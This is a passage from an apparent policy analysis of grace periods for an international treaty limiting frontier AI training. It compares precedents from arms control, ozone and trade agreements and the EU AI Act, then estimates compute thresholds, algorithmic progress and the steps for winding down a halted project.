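The Convention's ten years, which people sometimes cite as a precedent for patience, applied to dismantling things that were already out of use. A training run is more like a working production plant, because it is making the thing that the treaty forbids. Owners of working plants had to stop production immediately and close the plants within 90 days. If an AI treaty followed this model, the company in the running example would stop its run on the first day, as it would under the MIRI draft. It would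 then have three months to shut the project down and hand over the half-trained model for safekeeping.

AI chips are more like the stored weapons. A government could declare them all within 30 days, put under inspection those it could, and lock away or switch off the rest to deal with later. A ban on training stored models further would be a useful equivalent of the rule against improving stored weapons.

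Waiting is more dangerous with chips than with chemical shells, because algorithms improve while the chips sit in storage. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 chips hidden for five years, the longest extension under the Chemical Weapons Convention, could then do what 243,000 can do today. A treaty that also restricted research on algorithms would slow this improvement, but even then an AI agency could not safely allow delays like those of Russia and the United States.

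Most of the reasons for those delays don't apply to data centres. An engineer can switch one off in minutes, and doing so doesn't require a town to accept an incinerator. Governments may need time to find small clusters and build space for them elsewhere, but this should take months rather than decades.

A bigger problem is that states may be less willing to comply with an AI agency's deadlines. The United States and Russia were glad to get rid of their old chemical weapons, which were expensive to guard and of little use. AI chips earn money every day, and a government may see them as essential to its security. The American and Russian record therefore shows how late states can be even when they want to comply. Syria under Assad is a better guide to how an unwilling state behaves. The members got quick results there for everything Syria declared, but almost none for what it left out.

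The Convention's milestones would also need to change. Inspectors can check a 45% target only if they know the total, as they did for the American stockpile but not for the weapons in China or Syria. If half of a country's chips are missing from the register, its government could report 100% progress on the other half. Setting deadlines by size of site, as in the tiers Scher and colleagues discuss, avoids this problem for the largest data centres, because inspectors can find them without relying on the government's count.

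Drafters of an AI agreement could adopt the Convention's rule for states that join late almost unchanged. The rule has no automatic grace period, so a government doesn't gain a fixed amount of extra time by staying outside, and the Council can demand results within weeks if the danger is great. The drafters should add a final deadline, since Iraq took nine years under the "as soon as possible" standard.

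## Which other grace periods ended and which did not

Russia and the United States missed their chemical weapons deadlines by years, but in the same period they met every deadline in a treaty on nuclear missiles, so one case is a poor guide to how grace periods end. Six other agreements gave some or all of their members time to comply, as did the European Union's AI Act. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), START I and the Mine Ban Treaty concern weapons. The other three are the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and two trade agreements, TRIPS and the GATT. The important facts about each grace period are how long it was, whether members could extend it, who checked on them while it ran, and whether it ended.

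### North Korea's eighteen months

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The inspections require a separate contract with the IAEA, called a safeguards agreement, which a country must bring into force within 18 months of joining. North Korea joined on 12 December 1985, so its deadline was June 1987. Its agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, "nearly five years overdue" (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*).

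Paperwork accounts for little of North Korea's delay. According to the *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), the IAEA's board approved the text in September 1991, so the remaining steps took only seven months. Before the approval, North Korea had tried to attach political conditions.

The NPT allows no extension of the deadline for a safeguards agreement, but it sets no automatic penalty for missing it. Dozens of members besides North Korea were late, mostly small countries with little to inspect. In June 1990 a British minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that North Korea was the only member with significant nuclear facilities and no safeguards agreement (Hansard, 1990).

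In the meantime, inspectors had access to only two research facilities, under an older agreement from 1977 that the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* mentions. The rest of the nuclear programme continued without inspections.

North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, contained surprises. It listed a home-built reactor running since 1986, a fuel factory, and two much larger reactors under construction. It also listed a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Fischer writes that the smaller of the two unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year.

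The government showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted it all in one operation in 1990. Plutonium changes slowly as it ages, so chemists can estimate when someone separated it from the fuel. The IAEA's samples pointed to several operations, and the waste did not match the plutonium. The inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or several kilograms.

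American satellite images then revealed two probable waste stores that North Korea had left out of its declaration and disguised, partly by planting trees. Samples from them might have settled the question, but North Korea said they were military buildings and refused entry. When the IAEA's board insisted, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that nobody could use the fuel to reconstruct the reactor's history.

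The crisis led to a second grace period. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its known plants and the United States promised to arrange two modern reactors. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which in practice meant waiting at least five to seven years. Critics objected that the United States was rewarding North Korea for stopping something it should never have started. Supporters reasonably answered that the freeze stopped the known plutonium production under inspection and that nobody had a better plan. The arrangement collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

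If inspectors had arrived in 1987, they could have counted the reactor's fuel almost from the beginning, but they arrived in 1992 and had to work out six years of history from samples and the owner's account. Even inspections that began on time might have missed undeclared facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the early NPT system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

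### Three dates in START I

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991 to reduce their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over its side of the treaty, which entered into force on 5 December 1994. By the treaty's counting rules, each side had begun with more than 10,000 warheads. The limits for each side fell in three phases:

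- by December 1997, 2,100 missiles and bombers with 9,150 warheads
- by December 1999, 1,900 with 7,950 warheads
- by December 2001, 1,600 with 6,000 warheads

Both sides met all three dates. At the last one, the United States counted about 5,950 warheads and Russia about 5,500. The treaty had no procedure for extending the dates.

Inspections began well before the first limit. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes routine visits, short-notice inspections of suspect activities, and a permanent presence at certain facilities, where inspectors checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Each country also watched the other by satellite. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus. Baker knows of no major failure in START I or the other treaties that used this kind of verification.

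The task was also fairly easy. START I counted warheads by the missiles and bombers that carried them, so a country could comply by blowing up silos and cutting up aircraft, without dismantling any warheads. Much of the equipment was old, and the United States paid for some of the work in the former Soviet states. Both sides had begun reducing their forces during the three years before the treaty entered into force, so they effectively had about ten years to comply instead of seven.

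The comparison with chemical weapons is useful because the same two governments, with many of the same financial problems, were on time with missiles but late with chemical weapons. Unlike destroying a missile silo, destroying chemical weapons can require an incinerator for nerve agent and the consent of the people who live downwind of it.

New START gave the United States and Russia seven years from 2011 to reach a single set of limits, with no interim milestones, and both countries met them by February 2018. This weakens the case that interim milestones explain the success of START I. A deadline in a signed treaty may also never become binding. The two countries signed START II in 1993 with a deadline of January 2003 and agreed in 1997 to move it to the end of 2007, but they never brought the treaty into force.

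### Mines in depots and mines in the ground

The Mine Ban Treaty, in force since 1999, has both a strict deadline and a flexible one. A member has four years to destroy its stocks of anti-personnel mines and cannot get an extension. It has ten years to clear mined land, but the other members can vote to extend that deadline repeatedly, by up to ten years each time. Both periods start when the treaty takes effect for that member.

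Few members still have stockpiled mines to destroy. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 of the 166 members at the time had destroyed their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, and most of the others had none. Greece and Ukraine still had stocks, although their deadlines had passed on 1 March 2008 and 1 June 2010, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Preliminary Observations on Stockpile Destruction and the Retention of Anti-Personnel Mines* (2025). Belarus and Turkey also missed the March 2008 deadline, but Turkey finished in 2011 and Belarus in 2017.

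Clearance has gone much more slowly. Landmine Monitor (2025) counts 31 members that have cleared all their land since 1999, though *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025), by the mine clearance charity MAG, calls Oman the 33rd to finish. Oman finished in 2025 and was the first to do so since 2020, according to UN News (2025). MAG's summary *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) reports that another 32 members still had clearance deadlines running. In 2014, the members had set a goal of a mine-free world by 2025.

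Croatia has since joined the list, which brings Landmine Monitor's count to 32. Its original deadline was in 2009, but the other members extended it to 2019 and then to 1 March 2026. Croatia used the extra time to finish the work, and its interior minister, Davor Božinović, announced on 27 February 2026 that the country was free of mines.

Destroying stored mines and clearing mined land are very different tasks, so comparing them does not show that members obey a deadline if nobody can extend it. Depots are easy to find, but buried mines, like the weapons the Japanese army buried in China, may be anywhere in a suspected area, so people have to search all of it. According to MAG, members released 1,114 square kilometres of land in 2024 and destroyed 105,640 mines while doing so. At that rate, they would need about 500 years to destroy as many mines as they have removed from their depots.

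Some exceptions suggest that the difficulty of the task matters at least as much as whether the deadline can be extended. Belarus and Ukraine inherited millions of small Soviet mines filled with a toxic liquid explosive, which ordinary demolition cannot destroy safely. Both countries missed the strict deadline. Oman had little contaminated land and finished ahead of schedule, although it could have asked for more time.

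The treaty has no inspection body. Members report on their own progress every year. They may send a fact-finding mission to a country they suspect of breaking the treaty, but they never have. This has worked fairly well for stockpiled mines, perhaps because most armies had little use for them.

Attitudes have changed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine still had a large stock of mines when the war began, and Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) accuses it of using mines and of unlawfully trying to suspend its treaty obligations. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all began to withdraw in 2025, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) confirms that some European states have left. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015, on time, and is now free to buy new ones. A member can therefore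 meet its deadline and later undo the result. A state could do the same under an AI treaty that let it dismantle its data centres and then leave.

### Ten extra years under the Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 5 lets a developing country delay compliance by ten years if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person per year. A country that exceeds this ceiling can lose the delay, which limits how much its use of these chemicals can grow during the grace period.

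For CFCs, the delay grew from ten years to 14. The members first planned for rich countries to stop using them by 2000 and developing countries by 2010. In 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996 and left the other unchanged. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

The Montreal Protocol's grace period for developing countries ended on schedule. By 2010 they reported almost no use of CFCs, apart from small exemptions for products such as asthma inhalers. Some had missed an interim milestone, and for each of those countries the members agreed on a plan with dates for catching up. Industry had found substitutes by then, and the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries pay into, had covered the extra cost of switching. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which made staying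 out unattractive.

Funding may have mattered more than extra time. Russia counted as a developed country, so it got no grace period. It missed the 1996 deadline and stopped making CFCs only at the end of 2000, after foreign governments had helped pay to close its plants.

The extra years allowed CFC use in developing countries to grow in the early 1990s. The 1999 freeze capped each country at its average use for 1995 to 1997, which rewarded countries for using more in those years. An AI treaty that capped each state's computing at its recent average would similarly give states an incentive to buy chips before the averaging period ended.

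Checks relied mainly on annual figures from governments, which miss anything a government doesn't know or doesn't report. Air measurements provided an independent check. In 2018 a group led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising since about 2012, when reported production was close to zero. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Inspectors looking for secret AI training have no equivalent of air measurements, which eventually pick up evidence of a violation anywhere in the world.

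Members can also tighten the timetable for a chemical the Protocol already covers, by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries. The change then binds every member without new ratifications. In 2007 they used this power to move the deadline for ending HCFCs, a group of substitutes for CFCs, from 2040 to 2030 in developing countries. Members of the other agreements compared here have not used a power to shorten grace periods as regularly.

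### Patents and the poorest countries

The TRIPS agreement sets minimum standards for patents, copyright and other intellectual property in all members of the WTO. It took effect with the WTO on 1 January 1995 and gave countries different amounts of time:

- rich countries had until 1996
- developing countries had until 2000, or 2005 for patents on types of product, such as medicines, that they had not previously protected
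- the least-developed countries had until 2006

Developing countries could not extend their deadlines. India had a strong reason to delay, because its companies made cheap copies of patented medicines, but it changed its law with effect from 1 January 2005. The agreement also imposed some duties during the transition. Developing countries could not move their laws further from the standards. From 1995, India had to accept patent applications for medicines and keep them on file until it could examine them. When it failed to set up a legally secure system for this, the United States brought a complaint and won, with the final ruling in December 1997.

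Under Article 66.1, the WTO's TRIPS Council "shall" extend the period when a least-developed country makes a properly reasoned request. The period was originally due to end in 2006, but the Council has extended it for the whole group three times, first to July 2013, then to July 2021 and now to July 2034. A country's exemption ends earlier if it stops being one of the least-developed. A separate extension for medicines runs to 2033.

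The two groups had the same duties, but only the one with a right to extensions still has a grace period. The rules differed because of differences between the countries. India had a large drug industry, a working patent office and trading partners who cared strongly about the outcome. The poorest countries had few patents to protect and badly needed cheap medicines, so rich countries lost little by waiting. Judging by Article 66.1, the system is working as intended, as supporters of the extensions would say. An AI agency could offer similar extensions to countries without large data centres, because their delay would not endanger other members.

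### Provisional for 47 years

The GATT had no deadline. Its founders negotiated it in 1947 as a temporary measure to start tariff cuts while they finished the charter of a larger body, the International Trade Organization. Eight countries, including the United States, Britain and France, began applying the GATT provisionally on 1 January 1948. The United States Congress never approved the charter, and President Harry Truman gave up on it in 1950. The provisional agreement stayed in use until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

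The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) succeeded as trade policy. Membership grew from 23 countries to more than 120, and successive rounds of negotiation cut industrial tariffs to a small fraction of their original level. Starting provisionally was clearly better than waiting for the International Trade Organization, which was never established.

The protocol of provisional application required members to follow much of the GATT only as far as their existing laws allowed, and this exemption lasted as long as provisional application did. The United States could therefore keep taxing subsidised imports under an old law without showing, as the GATT otherwise required, that they harmed an American industry. It agreed to change this in 1979. Even the WTO agreement kept an exception for American laws that reserve domestic shipping for American-built ships.

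No one had promised to end the exemption by a given date. If an AI agreement applied provisionally on the same terms, the government in the running example could argue that it had to stop the company's training run only if its existing laws gave it the power to do so.

### How the EU moved its AI deadlines

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but takes effect in stages. Its most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Before the rules for high-risk systems had begun to apply, the EU moved the dates:

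- for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027
- for AI in regulated products, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the new dates, which are 16 and 12 months later than the old ones.

The change took effect only six days before the old rules would have applied. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the first deadline. The Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July.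 A company planning for August 2026 could not be certain until that summer whether it had to comply.

The regulation attributes the delay mainly to public bodies and standards organisations. Companies that follow official technical standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked two European standards organisations in May 2023 to write these standards by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the others are still unfinished. Some national governments were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules.

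The Commission had proposed that the rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with the two later dates as a backstop. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but don't speed up the writing of standards. The regulation calls for the Commission to have the necessary support ready in time "to avoid further delays".

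The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only postponed the problem, because the Act will still demand too much of high-risk systems at the later date. People who want stricter rules can complain instead that a company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little over competitors that waited, and that all of them now have some reason to expect that the next date could move too.

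The delay also lets more systems escape the rules. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers now have sixteen more months to get a first unit onto the market. This rewards them for finishing early, as treaties that ban only future training runs also do.

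Still, the EU did not postpone everything. According to a guide on an independent website, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU did not roll back any rule already in force. The duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to frontier AI, began in August 2025 as planned, and enforcement followed in August 2026. The same regulation that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the regulation entered into force. Lawmakers were evidently willing to set a short deadline for a clear prohibition and give more time for duties that depended on unfinished standards.

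The EU could make these changes with an ordinary law. Treaty members would usually need much wider agreement, which makes it harder to correct a bad deadline but also to weaken a good one.

### How far the comparison goes

These few cases were chosen because they are well known and have clear dates. Transitions that ended quietly attract less attention, so the selection may make grace periods look more troublesome than they usually are. The opposite bias is also possible, because the selection omits treaties that collapsed in negotiation over their deadlines.

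The bigger difficulty is that negotiators tend to forbid extensions when they expect the work to be easy and allow them when they expect it to be hard. Strict deadlines would then have a better record even if strictness made no difference. The Mine Ban Treaty looks like an example, and nobody can test what would have happened if its two rules had been swapped.

Outcomes are also hard to compare. The Montreal Protocol's record covers more than a hundred governments, compared with one for North Korea. A transition may count as finished because inspectors counted the missiles or because a government submitted a form. The harm from delay varies widely too, since a poor country's delay in enforcing patents is far less dangerous than a delay that gives a government time to build a bomb.

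The table uses each period's original length and gives the outcome as of December 2026, or the latest count available.

| Case | Length | Extendable? | Checks during the period | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea's safeguards agreement | 18 months | No | Inspections at two research facilities | Nearly five years late; inspectors then found signs of undeclared plutonium |
| START I | 7 years in three phases | No procedure for it | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | All three dates met |
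| Mine Ban Treaty, stocks | 4 years | No | Members' annual reports | 94 members finished; Greece and Ukraine in breach in 2025 |
| Mine Ban Treaty, clearance | 10 years | Yes, repeatedly | Members' annual reports | 32 members finished, counting Croatia; about as many still clearing |
| Montreal Protocol, CFCs in developing countries | 10 years, in practice 14 behind rich countries | Members can vote to change the dates | Annual reports and measurements of the air | Ended in 2010 with small exemptions; some illegal production later |
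| TRIPS, developing countries | 5 years, or 10 for some patents | No | Reviews of national laws and legal complaints | Ended in 2000 and 2005 |
| TRIPS, least-developed countries | 11 years from the start of the WTO | Yes, on request | Reviews in the TRIPS Council | Extended three times, now to 2034 |
| GATT, provisional application | No fixed length | No end date to extend | Complaints by other members | Lasted 47 years, until the WTO replaced it |
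| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | 2 years, or 3 for AI in products | Only by a new law | None for duties not yet in force | Moved by 16 and 12 months before taking effect |

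## How much AI development fits into a grace period

North Korea's reactor kept making plutonium while the country's safeguards agreement was overdue, but a small reactor takes years to make enough for a few bombs. A data centre can complete a forbidden training run in days, and researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models on the same chips.

### What 120 days of computing can produce

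Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, at the speed assumed in their registration schedule. One chip therefore performs

10^22 ÷ (16 × 7.3) ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day

or about 10^22 FLOP in 120 days, the time that the MIRI draft gives states to register their chips. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, a company reaches the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days and 10^25 in about 120. With 10,000, it reaches 10^24 in just over a day and 10^26 by the deadline.

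A run of 10^26 FLOP is large even for late 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that. A company with 10,000 chips could therefore match the computing used for a leading model in the time a government has to fill in the register.

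The company might not get an equally good model. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and a hidden project would need equally good methods. Scher and colleagues also call their assumptions about chip speed optimistic. At the slower speed assumed in the first section, the company would need about 24,000 chips.

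Still, backslashN (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for most agreements that rely on limiting computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that the outlook depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities need.

The MIRI draft forbids all such runs from the first day. But inspectors cannot check a cluster they don't know about, so for up to 120 days the ban may depend on trust and national intelligence services. Those services can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips or more, but a hidden site just below that size could come close to 10^26 FLOP before the deadline.

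If a treaty gave the company in the running example 120 days to stop, the damage would be more predictable. The company's run is two months old, so it would be three times as large by the deadline, however many chips the company has.

Four months is also a long time commercially. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a six-week delay as very substantial because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A grace period that let one company finish its run while its rivals stopped could determine which of them led the industry when the limits took effect.

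### A fixed limit allows more every year

FLOP limits also weaken as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined results from many tests into a single capability score for each model and assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

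e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If research continues at that pace, a fixed limit allows the equivalent of 1.8 times as much computing after 120 days and six times as much after a year. The yearly estimate of six is very uncertain, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six. The table shows what a fixed limit would allow at different rates, compared with today.

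| Yearly gain from algorithms | After 120 days | After 1 year | After 10 years | Years until a run of 10^24 FLOP equals one of 10^26 today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 3 times | 59,000 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.8 times | 6 times | 60 million times | 2.6 |

Nobody knows whether such gains can continue for a decade, so the ten-year figures are not forecasts. But even the lowest rate would make a ten-year timetable like the one for chemical weapons meaningless. After ten years of annual doubling, a single H100 could do in 11 days what 1,000 of them now do in 12. If a state finished registering its large clusters only in the tenth year, they would be the wrong thing to register, because any office with a few chips could by then do the forbidden work.

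When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the higher figure could miss capable models. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

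Progress may be slower under a treaty because some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a large one. If a treaty kept all runs small, part of the measured sixfold gain might never appear. Davidson expects this correction to be minor when the amount of computing power stays constant, but the MIRI limit is a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP mark, so the effect there could be larger.

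A hidden project trying to match existing models might progress faster than the average. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how quickly the cost of matching an earlier model falls. A commenter objected that the results depend mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient algorithms.

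Companies can also improve an old model without repeating its first and largest stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A grace period would let this work continue unless its rules also limited post-training, as the MIRI draft does.

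Members could respond by lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the CTB can lower it immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. At the sixfold rate, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP after 120 days and 1.7 × 10^23 after a year. Monitoring would then have to extend to smaller clusters each year, or cover them from the start, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes.

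### How a research ban changes the sum

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that a limit on computing does not by itself pause AI development. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that if training runs stopped growing, the most capable models would still improve at slightly more than half their usual speed. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

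If everyone obeyed the ban, the limit of 10^24 FLOP would be as strict in ten years as it is today. If the ban only halved the pace, a sixfold yearly gain would become about 2.4-fold, which still compounds to nearly 8,000-fold over a decade. A ban that works moderately well therefore gives members a few more years to bring small clusters under control, but does not make a ten-year timetable safe.

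The research ban may also start later than the training ban. A research division within the CTB first has to decide which work is banned and which may continue under supervision. Governments also have to appoint agencies and may have to pass laws with penalties. Until then, members are bound by a general promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI", and researchers could argue for months about what it covers.

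That delay matters because a government can lock up chips on day 120, but it can't take back a method that researchers learned on day 20. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. One such discovery during the grace period would matter much more than the average gain of 1.8.

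Stopping a large training run could even help algorithm research by freeing its chips. Ten thousand H100s can run about 85 experiments a day of 10^22 FLOP each, and the draft requires no approval for training runs below that size. The experiments might violate the research ban, but inspectors would have to judge their purpose as well as their size.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that shows why this matters:

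progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If a treaty cut the computing power available for experiments by 90% and all the researchers stayed, progress would fall to about 35% of its former speed, and a sixfold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.9-fold. A cap on this computing could therefore achieve much of the effect of a research ban during the first months, without anyone having to define which ideas are forbidden.

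*AI 2040*, a plan from AI Futures Project, takes the opposite approach to research. Humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 but makes all AI research public. Publication lets governments and companies see what everyone has discovered, but it also helps anyone with hidden chips. Publishing would be especially risky during a grace period, before inspectors knew where the chips were.

### Winding down a project

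A company that has to end a forbidden project must do more than stop the computers. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Step | Time needed | What the MIRI draft provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the run | Minutes to hours | An immediate halt; only the CTB can allow the run to resume |
| Secure the saved copies | Hours to restrict access, weeks or months to improve security | No rule for a halted run |
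| Delete the saved copies | Hours, but proof may be impossible | No rule for a halted run |
| Move staff to other work | Months | Monitoring of former researchers' employment |
| Keep existing models available | No interruption if inspectors can check the chips | Permission under supervision; otherwise the chips go off |

During training, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which they can resume. Suppose the run in the example needed 90 days and the company stopped it after 60. A government that left the treaty could finish the model in 30 days if the company had kept the checkpoint from day 60, but would need the full 90 days if the company had deleted every copy.

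Deleting the checkpoint is safer than keeping it, but deletion destroys an expensive asset, and no inspector can be sure that an engineer did not keep a copy. The alternative is to seal the checkpoint in a store that neither the company nor its government can open alone. The MIRI draft's articles on training, chips and research do not specify which option applies. Miotti's treaty bans possession as well as training but has no procedure for deletion. Drafters should specify what happens to the checkpoint, because that determines how much of the forbidden work survives the halt.

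Putting good security in place takes longer than halting training. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. The delay was voluntary and the run had not started, so it is weak evidence of how a company would react to an order to abandon a run. But it suggests that a leading developer may need weeks to improve its security. A treaty would require that work just as many of the people who know the systems were leaving.

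Moving those people would probably take longest. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. It opened more than two years after the Soviet Union broke up, and a treaty with a 120-day deadline would need such a program much sooner. A company can reassign some of its own staff. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety.

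The company can keep its existing services running while it does all this. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies shift computing away from making models more capable and publish audited figures on how they use it. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing for capability research from 64% to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. They designed the plan as a slowdown and expect a 15% cap from January 2027 to delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI progress, by only about a year. The accounting is the useful part for a treaty, because it would let members see a project shrink while its customers kept their service. Auditors would also have to watch the customer traffic, since companies use some of it for training.

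### The case for some grace

Owners have a reasonable claim to compensation. Under the US Constitution, the government must pay when it seizes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues suggest using this power to move chips into monitored sites. At their 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million. The value of a half-trained model is harder to settle, because the company would point to the revenue it expected and the government could reply that finishing the model would be illegal. Such disputes can last years, but a court can decide the price after the run has stopped, so the need to compensate owners is a good reason to set up a claims procedure but a poor reason to let training continue.

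Continuity is a more persuasive argument where hospitals or businesses depend on an existing model. The MIRI draft's rule on switching off unverified chips could end a harmless service overnight. A short exemption for named models would avoid that, and it would carry little risk if engineers first replaced the fast connections between the chips with slow ones, because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than serving users does.

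A sudden stop may also lead people to continue the work in secret. An owner who expects to lose everything by declaring a cluster has a strong reason not to declare it, and secret projects can more easily recruit researchers who have lost their income. Extra time to train would not solve this, since the owner would face the same choice later with a more valuable model to protect. Payment for declared chips, new jobs for researchers and an amnesty for late registration would reduce the incentive to hide without allowing any more of the prohibited training.

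The best practical reason for a few months' grace is that data centres take time to build. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build would take 12 months. A government that needed a large new building for its scattered clusters would have to match the record to meet a 120-day deadline. It could avoid the problem by switching the chips off and storing them under seal until the building was ready.

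The same figures are a reason to avoid a transition of a year or more, unless the treaty also freezes construction. A state could build a gigawatt-scale site in 12 months and end the grace period with far more computing power than it had when it joined. Even a freeze would protect only against the largest projects, because 1,000 H100s fit into about 125 ordinary servers and could complete a forbidden run in 12 days.

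## Whether monitoring can arrive in steps

If 1,000 chips can complete a forbidden training run in 12 days, inspectors enforcing a limit on training would have to find clusters that small and tell what they are computing. Some of the tools exist but work much better on large sites than on small ones, and others need years of development. Any agency would therefore have to start with partial monitoring, whatever its treaty required.

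Inspectors have to check that the chips they know about are doing only permitted work, and make sure that nobody is using chips they don't know about. An agency could do the first job perfectly and still fail at the second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way.

### What each step would miss

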